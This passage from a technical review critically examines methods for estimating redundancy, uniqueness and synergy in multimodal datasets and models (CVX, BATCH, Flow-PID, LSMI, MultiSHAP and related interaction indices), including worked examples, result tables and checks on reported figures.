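| | Flow-PID | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| | "Truth" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

Every method identified the main type of information. In a mixed dataset whose label depended on the second modality's own vector and the shared one, CVX estimated synergy to be the largest component, at 0.05 bits. The true synergy was zero, because the second modality contained everything relevant to the label.

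The "true" values are not reliable enough to prove that Flow-PID is the most accurate, although it looks that way. Liang and colleagues calculated the total information from the accuracy of the best model they had trained, using the upper bound log₂(accuracy) + H(Y). For two equally common classes, an accuracy of 75% gives 0.58 bits. But a classifier that is 75% sure of every answer has only 0.19 bits, and any classifier with 75% accuracy has at most 0.50 bits, which it reaches when it is certain about half the examples and guesses the rest. If 75% is the best achievable accuracy, the real total is between 0.19 and 0.50 bits. On the redundant data, the totals from CVX (0.21) and BATCH (0.33) are then both plausible, and Flow-PID's total (0.51) is slightly too high.

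The supposed true value of zero redundancy on the synergistic data is also doubtful, because it requires each modality to be useless alone. Suppose the label is whether the sum of two independent standard Gaussian numbers is positive. Each number alone then provides 0.28 bits about the label, and together they provide 1 bit, so 28% of the information is redundant and 72% is synergistic. Flow-PID's estimates of 0.12 for redundancy and 0.30 for synergy are in almost the same proportion. The actual label rule was more complicated, but the redundancy that all three methods found may well be real.

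### Disagreement on real data

The methods disagree much more on real data. The table shows two sets of questions about images, VQA 2.0 and CLEVR, and two sets of videos, MUStARD for sarcasm and UR-FUNNY for humour. (The 0.30 bits of synergy given earlier for MUStARD is an average over three pairs of modalities.)

| Data | Method | R | U₁ | U₂ | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | CVX | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.92 | 6.58 |
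| | BATCH | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| CLEVR | CVX | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 5.16 | 6.19 |
| | BATCH | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| MUStARD, audio and text | BATCH | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| | Flow-PID | 0.66 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| UR-FUNNY, video and text | BATCH | 0.06 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| | Flow-PID | 0.04 | 0 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 1.26 |

A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit. Liang and colleagues state that they kept only the yes-or-no questions from VQA 2.0 and CLEVR, but the CVX totals are more than 6 bits, so either they used other answers too or the numbers are wrong. They recommend using the estimates only to judge which part is largest, which is synergy with both CVX and BATCH.

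The Flow-PID totals for the videos are impossible too, probably because a flow requires a continuous target and no smooth reversible function can turn a yes-or-no label into a Gaussian variable. The largest part for the videos also differs between Flow-PID and BATCH. Zhao and colleagues count Flow-PID's higher totals as an advantage because models often reach 75% accuracy on datasets where BATCH estimates less than 0.5 bits. But 75% accuracy can require as little as 0.19 bits, as calculated above.

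### Small medical datasets

Small samples are a serious problem in medicine. Liang and colleagues applied CVX to tissue images and genetic data from 479 patients with lower-grade glioma (a brain tumour) and 209 with pancreatic cancer. They grouped the data from each modality into three clusters and survival times into four categories. They estimated synergy at 0.02 bits for glioma and 0.15 bits for pancreatic cancer.

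Some of this is chance. In a small sample, even unrelated variables appear to share information. For variables with a and b categories and n examples, the average amount is about

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

With 209 patients, the nine pairs of clusters would appear to provide 0.08 bits about survival even if they were unrelated to it, and each modality alone would appear to provide 0.02. Subtracting the two single-modality values from 0.08 shows that chance adds about 0.04 bits to synergy minus redundancy. For glioma, the same calculation gives about 0.02 bits, as much as the entire synergy estimate. The pancreatic result is well above chance and fits earlier survival models, in which combining the modalities helped more for pancreatic cancer than for glioma.

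The number of clusters matters even more. With 20 clusters per modality, as in the team's larger datasets, there would be 400 possible pairs for 209 patients. Many pairs would contain only one patient and would therefore appear to predict survival perfectly, so most of the estimated synergy would be an artefact.

Ding, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an information theoretic approach for selecting multimodal data fusion methods*, tested these estimates on seven pairs of modalities from four groups of patients with lung cancer, prostate cancer or glioblastoma. The PID values were consistent with the performance of trained models 0% of the time for three pairs, between 66% and 89% for three others, and 100% for only one. They conclude that the current estimates are not accurate enough to be a reliable tool, and propose choosing the estimation parameters systematically and reporting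 the uncertainty of each value. Both seem essential, because chance easily produces synergy in small samples.

### What different models capture

Liang and colleagues trained ten model designs on the artificial datasets and estimated the PID of their predictions. The table shows redundancy on the redundant data, average uniqueness on the two unique datasets, and synergy on the synergistic data. The numbers come from the paper's full results because its summary table lists some of them under different models. The averages are the same in both.

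| Design | R | U | S | Accuracy on synergistic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 72% |
| Additive: average of two separate models | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Additive, with a penalty for disagreement | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 66% |
| Trained to align the two modalities' features | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 63% |
| Multiplies matching features | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 66% |
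| Multiplies features with learned weights | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 65% |
| Multiplies all pairs of features (tensor) | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 73% |
| Multimodal transformer | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 72% |
| Tensor plus each modality's own features | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 74% |
| Must also reconstruct its inputs | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 74% |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 68% |

The team concludes that synergy is the hardest type for models to capture. That is partly because half the designs did not learn the synergistic task well. The five designs with at least 72% accuracy had 0.29 to 0.34 bits of synergy, and the rest had at most 0.14. If the synergistic data also contain redundancy, as all three estimators suggest, even a perfect model would have less than the maximum synergy.

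Additive models can have synergy, so the additive model's 0.13 bits may not be an error. The totals are more worrying, because the four parts for the tensor model on the synergistic data add up to only 0.49 bits. A classifier's inputs fully determine its predictions, so the parts should add up to 1 bit if the classifier predicts each class half the time.

A separate test gives better evidence that the estimates are meaningful. Models with more uniqueness for a modality lost more accuracy when that modality was missing (a correlation of 0.8). Where uniqueness was close to zero, the loss correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01). This is expected because a model that loses one of two redundant inputs still has the other.

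### Agreement and model selection

The averages of 0.37 and 0.21 are amounts of information in the models' predictions. The team also defines a score for how well a model matches a dataset, called agreement. For each of the four parts, it multiplies the part's share of the dataset's information by the amount in the model's predictions, and then adds up the results:

α = Σ (part in dataset / total in dataset) × part in model

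For a dataset that is 80% synergy and 20% redundancy, a model with 0.3 bits of synergy and 0.1 bits of redundancy has an agreement of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.81 on the artificial datasets. However, doubling all four parts of a model's information also doubles its agreement, and the team notes that a model's total information is a good indicator of accuracy. The correlation may therefore have little to do with matching the right types of information.

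To choose models for a new dataset, the team computes each part's share of the total, finds the artificial dataset with the most similar shares, and recommends the three designs that did best on it. On six real datasets, the recommended designs reached between 95% and 100% of the best design's accuracy. These percentages make the method look more useful than it is. On the intensive-care data, every design listed scored 91% or 92%, so any of them would have reached at least 98.9% of the best accuracy.

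MUStARD is a harder test because the designs differ more, and the recommendations did worst there, at 95%. The advice to use more complex interactions for synergistic data also looks weakest there. Audio and text had 0.37 bits of synergy, but the additive and aligned models both scored 70% on them, compared with 63% for the model with learned multiplication and 59% for the tensor model. MUStARD has only 690 videos, so the exact differences mean little. But if much of its synergy comes from combining two noisy signals, an additive model may be enough.

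Flow-PID chose better designs for MUStARD (98% of the best accuracy) but worse ones for UR-FUNNY (97%, compared with 99% for the original method).

### Asking people

Real datasets have no known PID values to check an estimator against, so researchers have used human judgments instead. In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave 50 examples from each of five datasets to 12 annotators in four groups of three.

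One group of annotators saw both modalities and the correct label, and gave four ratings from 0 to 5. They rated redundancy by how much the modalities give the same prediction separately and together. They rated each modality's uniqueness by how much it allows a prediction that the other does not, and synergy by how much a prediction is possible only with both.

The other groups predicted the label themselves. In one group, different people saw the first modality, the second or both. People in the last two groups made a prediction from one modality, then saw the other and said whether it changed their answer.

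The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.72 for labels predicted from both modalities, but only 0.43 to 0.54 for the direct ratings. The 0.49 reported for synergy overstates agreement within most of the datasets, since alpha was between −0.07 and −0.03 on each of the three video datasets and on VQA 2.0. Perfect agreement on the fifth dataset, CLEVR, would raise the average only to 0.16, so the 0.49 presumably comes from pooling all the examples. The annotators apparently agreed that questions about images need both modalities more than the videos do, but not on which videos need both.

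The earlier estimator paper used the same questions and reports a much higher overall alpha, 0.68 to 0.72, but the same near-zero figures for UR-FUNNY and MUStARD. It doesn't explain how the overall alpha can be so high given those two figures, and it gives the number of examples per dataset as 50 in one place and 10 in another.

### Converting answers into PID values

Liang and colleagues also converted people's predictions into R, U₁, U₂ and S. They used the predictions from each modality alone as the inputs and the prediction from both as the label, then solved the same convex problem as CVX. For MUStARD, this gave R = 0.13, U₁ = 0.36, U₂ = 0.01 and S = 0.32 bits. The version in which people revised their answers gave 0.09, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.16 bits. U₁ was the largest in both cases, as it was in the direct ratings. They recommend the conversion for subjective tasks such as sarcasm, because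 people agree more on labels than on ratings.

However, the conversion can miss synergy entirely. On an XOR task, someone who sees only one bit has to guess. If everyone always guesses "no", the two guesses provide no information about the answer, and the converted synergy is 0 instead of 1 bit. The conversion is likely to overestimate synergy for free-text answers such as those to VQA 2.0. With only 50 questions, most pairs of guesses occur only once, so they appear to determine the answer. This may explain much of the 4 to 4.5 bits of synergy the study found there.

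### Comparing people with the estimators

The estimator paper compares direct ratings with CVX and BATCH on six datasets. Liang and colleagues rescaled the ratings to roughly match the estimates' total, so only the proportions are informative. AV-MNIST pairs images of digits with spoken digits, and MOSEI consists of opinion videos with sentiment labels.

| Dataset | People: R, U₁, U₂, S | Estimator: R, U₁, U₂, S |
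|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST | 0.57, 0.61, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0.97, 0.03, 0.08 |
| VQA 2.0 | 0, 0, 0, 6.58 | 0.79, 0.87, 0, 4.92 |
| CLEVR | 0, 0, 0, 6.19 | 0.55, 0.48, 0, 5.16 |
| MOSEI | 0.32, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.26, 0.49, 0.03, 0.04 |
| UR-FUNNY | 0.04, 0.05, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.01, 0.08 |
| MUStARD | 0.13, 0.17, 0.04, 0.16 | 0.14, 0.01, 0.01, 0.30 |

They report that the largest part was the same in human ratings and in the estimates on four datasets, but their numbers show a match on only three. On MOSEI, people rated redundancy highest, while BATCH estimated mostly uniqueness. The match is clearest on VQA 2.0 and CLEVR, whose designers made both the question and the image necessary. On the three video datasets, where the answer is less obvious, the largest part in people's ratings was never the largest in BATCH's estimates.

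People can make these judgments about data because they see the inputs and the label, and can consider what they would conclude from each input alone. But their judgments cover only the information that a person can use. The human ratings exclude the intensive-care data and a dataset of app screens because rating them requires specialist knowledge.

Annotators' judgments don't show which inputs a trained model uses. An annotator may correctly decide that "What colour is the car?" requires the photograph, while a model answers "red" because that was the most common answer in training. Showing annotators the model's answer instead of the correct one would not help, because the model could answer "red" with or without using the photograph. To find out which inputs the model uses, researchers have to change them or analyse its predictions over many examples.

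## LSMI: synergy and redundancy for a single example

CVX, BATCH and Flow-PID each give one set of values for a whole dataset, which can hide differences between examples. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, give an extreme case, which can be restated with videos. Suppose the label is yes or no with equal probability. In half the videos the words reveal the label and the picture is blank, and in the other half the picture reveals it and there are no words. Both modalities have the same statistical relationship with the label, so the Bertschinger definition gives no uniqueness. It splits the 1 bit of information into 0.5 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, although in each video all the information is unique to one modality.

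*Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (Yang, Wang and Hu, 2025) introduced LSMI (Lightweight Sample-wise Multimodal Interaction), which estimates the four parts for each example. Local InterSHAP also scores single examples, but it measures a model's output rather than information about the label.

### Information that misleads

The information that one input x provides about one outcome y is called pointwise information:

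i(x; y) = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

The average of pointwise mutual information over all examples is the ordinary mutual information. This average is never negative, but the value for a single example can be. In the earlier case, half of all patients are ill and each test is wrong 20% of the time. If an ill patient tests positive, the probability of illness rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the result provides log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. If an ill patient tests negative, the probability falls to 0.2 and the result provides log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 bits, which is negative because the result was misleading. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits.

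The PID equations also hold for a single example, whose values are written in lower case, so r again determines u₁, u₂ and s. Setting r to the smaller of i(x₁; y) and i(x₂; y) fails when their signs differ. If an ill patient tests positive on the first test and negative on the second, the smaller value is −1.32 bits, which would mean that the tests share 1.32 bits of misinformation even though the first was right.

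There are several ways around this. One measure, by Robin Ince, counts information as redundant only if both inputs change the surprise of the outcome in the same direction, as Liardi and colleagues explain. Shared exclusions, the measure from *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020), uses only what both observers know. LSMI uses Finn and Lizier's solution, which splits pointwise information into two parts:

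i(x; y) = h(x) − h(x | y), where h(x) = −log p(x) and h(x | y) = −log p(x | y)

The first part is how surprising the input is overall, and the second is how surprising it is among cases with outcome y. Neither can be negative if x has a limited set of possible values, so it makes sense to take the smaller value of each part separately:

r = min{ h(x₁), h(x₂) } − min{ h(x₁ | y), h(x₂ | y) }

For the patient with conflicting results, h(x) is 1 bit for both tests, because positive and negative results are equally common. Among ill patients, a positive result has 0.32 bits of surprise and a negative one has 2.32. This gives r = 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, u₁ = 0 and u₂ = −2, so the misinformation is now unique to the second test. If the tests' errors are independent, the conflicting results leave the probability of illness at 50%. The two results together then provide no information, so s = 1.32, which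 is strangely high.

The averages over all patients are also strange. The formula gives R = 0.60, U₁ = U₂ = −0.32 and S = 0.50, while the Bertschinger definition gives 0.28, 0, 0 and 0.18. Finn and Lizier also consider an input that determines the answer, paired with an unrelated coin toss. They get 1 bit of redundancy, −1 bit of uniqueness for the coin and 1 bit of synergy. They concede that "it would be dubious to refer to this as synergy" and prefer the term "complementary information". Their measure allows these negative values, but it obeys the chain rule, and the Bertschinger definition does not.

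### How LSMI estimates the parts

1. Train one classifier on each modality and a third on both. Their predicted probabilities for the true label give the three pointwise informations.
2. For each modality, fit a model of how common different inputs are, which gives h(x). LSMI uses KNIFE, which represents the distribution as a mixture of Gaussians.
3. Calculate h(x | y) = h(x) − i(x; y), which follows from Bayes' rule.
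4. Calculate r, then u₁, u₂ and s. Average them over the examples to get R, U₁, U₂ and S.

KNIFE overestimates the average entropy by an amount equal to the mismatch between the fitted distribution and the real one, so training reduces the mismatch. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026), which applies LSMI to images and text, used six Gaussians per mixture and stopped training early to limit overfitting.

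LSMI is fast because it never has to search for a distribution with minimal information. On Food-101, a set of food photographs with text in 101 classes, it took 504 seconds, compared with 59,680 for BATCH. The speedup depends on the number of classes, though *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey, describes LSMI as orders of magnitude faster. With two classes, it was only about four or five times as fast.

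The second step has a serious weakness for continuous features, because p(x) is then a density, so h(x) can be negative and depends on the units. Finn and Lizier defined their measure for discrete values and left continuous ones for future work. LSMI uses natural logarithms, so its results are in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). Multiplying every feature in a modality by 10 adds 2.3 nats per feature to both its h(x) and its h(x | y). With 100 features, the increase is 230 nats, whereas a label with 101 classes has at most 4.6 nats of entropy.

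When the gap in entropy is this large, both minima come from the same modality, and r is that modality's own information. Suppose one modality determines the label and the other is noise. If the noise has much lower entropy, r is 0 and all the information is correctly counted as unique. Changing the units so that the informative modality has the lower entropy would give the same data 4.6 nats of redundancy, −4.6 of uniqueness for the noise and 4.6 of synergy. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) applies a continuous version of the measure to sources that all have the same variance, so units play no part there.

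### Boolean circuits and correlated Gaussians

Yang and colleagues first tested LSMI on logical rules with a little Gaussian noise added to the inputs. The correct synergy for XOR is 0.693 nats, and LSMI, CVX and BATCH all came within 0.003 nats of it. The table shows the other two rules. In "XOR + NOT", half the examples follow XOR, and in the other half the label is the opposite of the second input.

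| Rule | Method | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | LSMI | 0.215 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.345 |
| | CVX | 0.210 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.342 |
| | BATCH | 0.200 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.322 |
| | Truth | 0.215 | 0 | 0 | 0.347 |
| XOR + NOT | LSMI | 0 | 0 | 0.336 | 0.347 |
| | CVX | 0 | 0 | 0.338 | 0.346 |
| | BATCH | 0.003 | 0 | 0.257 | 0.381 |
| | Truth | 0 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 |

LSMI closely matched the true values, but those values come from the Bertschinger definition, which LSMI does not use. Finn and Lizier's formula, applied to OR without noise, gives R = 0.39, U₁ = U₂ = −0.17 and S = 0.52 nats. The added noise may explain why LSMI matched Bertschinger's definition instead. If the noise makes the two entropies differ enough in each example, r equals the information that one input alone gives about the output, which for OR averages 0.216 nats.

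The second test used Gaussian data and varied the correlation between the modalities given the label from −1 to 1 in seven steps. Each modality's relationship with the label stayed the same, so only synergy should change under the Bertschinger definition. At a correlation of 1, the modalities are copies and there is no synergy. As the correlation falls, their errors cancel more and synergy rises. In the paper's plots, LSMI's estimates are close to the true values, while those from CVX and BATCH follow the trend but get the amounts wrong.

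This is a useful test of whether a synergy estimate rises in steps, but it provides little evidence about functional interaction, because the best classifier is additive if the classes differ only in their means. It is also puzzling that LSMI's redundancy matched a constant, because Finn and Lizier's redundancy can depend on the correlation. In the medical example, that redundancy is 0.60 bits if the tests' errors are independent and 0.28 bits if they always coincide.

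### Datasets mixed in known proportions

The third test most directly checks whether estimates follow the amount of interaction. The team built three datasets, one with only redundant examples, one with only unique examples and one with only synergistic examples. In redundant examples both modalities contain the answer, in unique ones Gaussian noise replaces one modality, and in synergistic ones the answer follows an XOR-like rule. They then mixed two types at a time in steps of a quarter, such as ¼ uniqueness and ¾ synergy, which added nine datasets for a total of 12.

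They report that LSMI followed the intended values well, and that CVX and BATCH were wrong mainly about synergy. But they show the results only as radar charts, without numbers or a measure of error. They also say the true values are asymmetric because of how they generated the data, so equal shares do not necessarily mean equal amounts of information.

The circuits partly test whether the estimates change in proportion to the true synergy. XOR + NOT is half synergy and half uniqueness, so going from pure XOR to this mixture should halve the synergy. LSMI's estimate fell from 0.691 to 0.347 and CVX's from 0.692 to 0.346, but BATCH's fell too little, from 0.690 to 0.381. This is good evidence of a proportional response, but only at two points and on very simple data.

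Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, used mixtures of the same kind to test models instead of estimators. Averaging separate single-modality models worked much worse when synergistic examples dominated. A jointly trained model did worse than the averaged models when half the examples were unique and half redundant.

### Videos, photographs and text

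On real data, Yang and colleagues used LSMI to find which categories of Kinetics-Sounds, a set of action videos with 31 classes, had the most redundancy, uniqueness and synergy. Playing the organ and playing the bagpipes were among the most redundant, shovelling snow was mainly visual, blowing one's nose was mainly auditory, and ripping paper and tickling were the most synergistic. Most of these results are plausible, and an average over the whole dataset could not show these differences between categories.

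Single examples also show the weakness of the redundancy formula. For a Food-101 example with a missing image, the text provided 4.6 nats of information and the image −1.5. LSMI gave a redundancy of r = −1.5 and a uniqueness of 6.1 for the text. Simply taking the minimum of the two values would give the same result, which Finn and Lizier's split was supposed to prevent.

The team then compared pairs of modalities in two video datasets, UCF-101 (actions) and MOSEI (opinions). The modalities included optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves, and frame difference, which is the change from one frame to the next.

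| Dataset | Pair | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | Video, optical flow | 2.111 | 2.483 | 0 | 0 |
| | Video, frame difference | 3.474 | 1.121 | 0 | 0 |
| | Optical flow, frame difference | 1.998 | 0.003 | 1.476 | 0.239 |
| MOSEI | Video, text | 0.121 | 0 | 0.163 | 0.005 |
| | Video, audio | 0.116 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.012 |
| | Audio, text | 0.127 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.002 |

In every pair, redundancy is almost exactly the information that the weaker modality provides alone, as it would under MMI. LSMI can behave this way when the modalities' entropies differ greatly. Across all the team's real datasets and models, the smaller of the two average uniqueness values never exceeds 0.09 nats. The MOSEI rows also give different values for the information that the text provides alone, with 0.121 + 0.163 = 0.284 nats in one pair and 0.375 nats in the other. The text is the same in both,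 so the difference must come from the estimates.

### Wrong labels and unfamiliar data

Changing an example's label can reverse the sign of its information. One example had 4.6 nats in total with the correct label, nearly all unique to the first modality. With a wrong label it had −13.5 nats, including −11.0 of uniqueness. This sign change could help find labelling errors, although the exact size of a negative total means little. Two other examples both had totals of −13.806. With 101 equally common classes, that corresponds to a probability of exactly 10⁻⁸ for the label, which is probably a lower limit set in the code.

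The next table compares familiar data with data from outside the training distribution.

| Dataset | Data | R | U₁ | U₂ | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | Familiar | 3.319 | 1.289 | 0 | 0.006 | 4.614 |
| | Unfamiliar | 2.511 | 0.504 | 0.053 | 0.698 | 3.766 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Familiar | 2.371 | 0.031 | 0.730 | 0.300 | 3.432 |
| | Unfamiliar | 1.864 | 0.083 | 0.386 | 0.559 | 2.892 |

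The paper concludes that synergy matters more on unfamiliar data, but almost no synergy was possible on the familiar data. On UCF-101, the first modality alone provided 4.608 of the 4.614 nats, so synergy could hardly exceed 0.006 nats.

These totals are suspiciously high. A label with 31 equally common classes has 3.434 nats of entropy, and the models captured 3.432. Such models classify only about 85% of Kinetics-Sounds test examples correctly. Each error lowers the average in proportion to its share of the examples, by at least 0.69 nats per error, because the model assigns the correct class a probability of at most ½. At 85% accuracy, the total therefore could not exceed about 3.33 nats. The reported totals must come from examples that the models fit almost perfectly, most likely training data. A single-modality classifier that has memorised its training labels makes redundancy or uniqueness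 look larger and synergy smaller.

### The dataset or the model

LSMI uses true labels, so it does not describe a model's predictions. But its probabilities come from trained classifiers, and the results depend heavily on them. For Kinetics-Sounds, the team's synergy estimates range from 0.024 to 1.445 nats, a sixtyfold difference on the same dataset. The highest came from a transformer in which they varied the number of layers that each modality passes through before fusion:

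| Separate layers | R | U₁ | U₂ | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.238 | 0.737 | 0 | 1.445 | 3.420 |
| 1 | 1.844 | 1.011 | 0 | 0.566 | 3.421 |
| 2 | 1.975 | 1.093 | 0 | 0.355 | 3.423 |
| 3 | 2.299 | 0.870 | 0 | 0.250 | 3.419 |
| 4 | 2.335 | 0.907 | 0 | 0.181 | 3.423 |

They interpret this as early fusion encouraging models to learn synergy. But the total hardly changes, while the information from the stronger modality alone rises from 1.98 nats with no separate layers to 3.24 with four. Synergy may therefore be high with early fusion because each modality's features have had less processing and are harder to classify by themselves. LSMI's values are best read as the information about the true labels in one model's features. These values would describe the dataset only if all three classifiers were close to the best possible.

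The estimates can still be useful for choosing training data. The team fine-tuned ImageBind, a model that aligns different modalities, on the examples with high redundancy. Accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds was 87.7%, compared with 85.4% after training on all the examples and 85.0% after training on only those with low redundancy. However, both single-modality classifiers usually label high-redundancy examples confidently, so choosing easy examples might have worked just as well. Other researchers use per-example estimates to reweight training.

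LSMI handles only two modalities at a time. Finn and Lizier's definition covers any number, but Yang and colleagues compare pairs because there is no agreed way to decompose information from three or more sources. Comparing pairs can miss synergy completely. For example, if the label depends only on whether an odd number of three bits are 1, every pairwise synergy is zero.

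## Scores for pairs of image regions and words

InterSHAP can detect that a model's answer to "What colour is the car?" depends on the image and the question together, but not whether the word "colour" interacts with the car or with the sky. To find out, researchers divide the image into square patches and the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then calculate a second difference for each pair of patch and token.

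When there are many parts, that second difference depends on which other parts are visible. For example, the word "car" may interact with a patch only when "colour" is also visible. Every method therefore averages over many sets of visible parts, called contexts, and the methods differ mainly in how they weight these contexts.

### MultiSHAP

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, apply the Shapley interaction index to patches and tokens. For each example, the method works as follows:

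1. Divide the image into 49 patches and the text into tokens.
2. Pick a random set of parts to keep. Set the other patches to zero and replace the other tokens with a mask token.
3. For every hidden patch and hidden token, reveal the patch, the token and then both, and compute the second difference.
4. Repeat for 128 random sets and average the results for each pair.

This gives an interaction matrix with one row per patch and one column per token. For questions, the output is the model's raw score for the correct answer; for captions, it is the similarity between the caption and the image. Wang and Wang call positive entries synergistic and negative ones suppressive. The synergy ratio is the sum of the positive entries divided by the sum of the absolute values of all entries, so a matrix with entries 3, 1, −2 and 0 has a ratio of 4/6, or 0.67.

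The experiments used 500 examples from each of four datasets, with three random seeds. The datasets were VQA 2.0; the GestaltMatcher Database, which contains photographs of people with rare genetic diseases, paired with diagnostic questions; and MSCOCO and Flickr30K, two sets of captioned photographs.

| Dataset | Model | Mean synergy ratio | Examples with a ratio above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | ViLT | 0.515 | 53% |
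| GestaltMatcher | GestaltMML | 0.517 | 53% |
| MSCOCO | CLIP | 0.558 | 51% |
| Flickr30K | CLIP | 0.537 | 56% |

All four averages are close to 0.5, which is what a matrix with random signs would give. Sampling error also pushes the ratio towards 0.5, since a given patch and token are both hidden in only about a quarter of the random sets, and each entry therefore averages only about 32 second differences. The ratio measures the balance of positive and negative interactions, not how much interaction there is, because multiplying every entry by ten leaves it unchanged.

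The ratio doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones either. Wang and Wang present six question-answering examples in detail. The three correct answers have ratios of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.41, and the three wrong ones have ratios of 0.46, 0.62 and 0.42. In the example with the highest ratio, the model called a white bottle top orange, and colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge had strong positive interactions. In another, the model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?" although the white dog had negative interactions. Wang and Wang reasonably conclude that both positive and negative interactions can help or hurt the model's answer.

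The ratio did fall when they replaced a true caption with a false one, from 0.57 to 0.47 for a picture of a baby holding a banana and from 0.60 to 0.50 for a picture of onions. They also found higher average ratios for diseases with more distinctive faces: 0.61 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, 0.59 for Noonan syndrome and 0.54 for Angelman syndrome. Three groups provide little evidence, and even the lowest of these averages is above the average for the GestaltMatcher sample.

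### Positive interaction and synergy in bits

In MultiSHAP, "synergy" means a positive second difference, which is not the same as synergy in bits. Suppose a patch and a token each contain one random bit, a hidden part counts as 0, and the model outputs 1 for "yes" if exactly one bit is 1. This is XOR, so there is 1 bit of synergy and no redundant or unique information. When both bits are 1, the second difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and in the other three cases it is 0. Because the only nonzero value is negative, MultiSHAP counts this pure synergy as suppression.

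If we measure the output for "no" instead, which is 1 minus the output for "yes", the −2 becomes +2. Swapping the answers reverses every sign in the matrix, but the information stays the same. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies second differences to robots that follow instructions, interprets the signs more cautiously, describing a positive value as "consistent with complementarity" and a negative one as consistent with either redundancy or suppression.

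### Choosing the contexts

The Shapley interaction index gives every size of context the same total weight. An image with 49 patches and a question with 8 tokens together have 55 parts besides the pair being scored, so each of the 56 possible context sizes, from 0 to 55 visible parts, gets 1/56 of the weight. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every individual context the same weight. Most contexts contain about half of the parts, so about 97% of the weight goes to contexts with 20 to 35 visible parts.

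The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are easy to confuse. Wang and Wang define the Shapley index and describe sampling that balances context sizes, but their written algorithm draws every set with equal probability, which estimates the Banzhaf index. *IMPACT-VLA* samples context sizes evenly and states that the result does not approximate the Shapley interaction index, but the average is exactly that index if every size is equally likely.

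Neither index satisfies the efficiency axiom, which requires the terms to add up to the output with everything visible minus the output with everything hidden. Both instead satisfy a recursive axiom, under which the term for a pair is one part's value when the other part is always present minus its value when the other part is always absent. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) argue that without efficiency, the Shapley interaction index can exaggerate interactions or give them signs that seem wrong.

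The Shapley-Taylor index replaces the recursive axiom with efficiency and adds the interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, a pure joint effect of several parts contributes to the terms for smaller groups only if those groups are the largest size the index reports. If the index stops at pairs, a three-part effect goes entirely to pairs. The term for a single part is then the change in output when that part is revealed while everything else stays hidden. An input with only one part visible is very unusual for most models.

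Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this favours the largest groups too much. Their index keeps efficiency but replaces interaction distribution with faithfulness, which requires the terms to be the best weighted approximation to the model's output across all sets of visible parts.

To compare the four indices, suppose a model outputs 1 when the word "red", the word "car" and a patch showing a red car are all visible, and 0 otherwise. An efficient index must give the three single parts and the three pairs scores that sum to 1.

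| Index | Each pair | Each single part | Total | Distinguishing axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.50 | Recursive, from Shapley values |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | Recursive, from Banzhaf values |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | Efficiency and interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | 0.50 | −0.17 | 1 | Efficiency and faithfulness |

Of the two efficient indices that Wenderoth and colleagues suggested trying, only Shapley-Taylor would stop InterSHAP's score for a pure joint effect from falling as modalities are added. With the same numbers, it gives 100% for any number of modalities. Faith-Shap barely helps, giving 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 75% with three modalities, the same as InterSHAP gives now, and 69% with four instead of 67%.

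### FIxLIP

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduce FIxLIP for models such as CLIP. It approximates the similarity between text and image for any set M of visible parts by a constant, a term for each visible part and a term for each visible pair:

similarity(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

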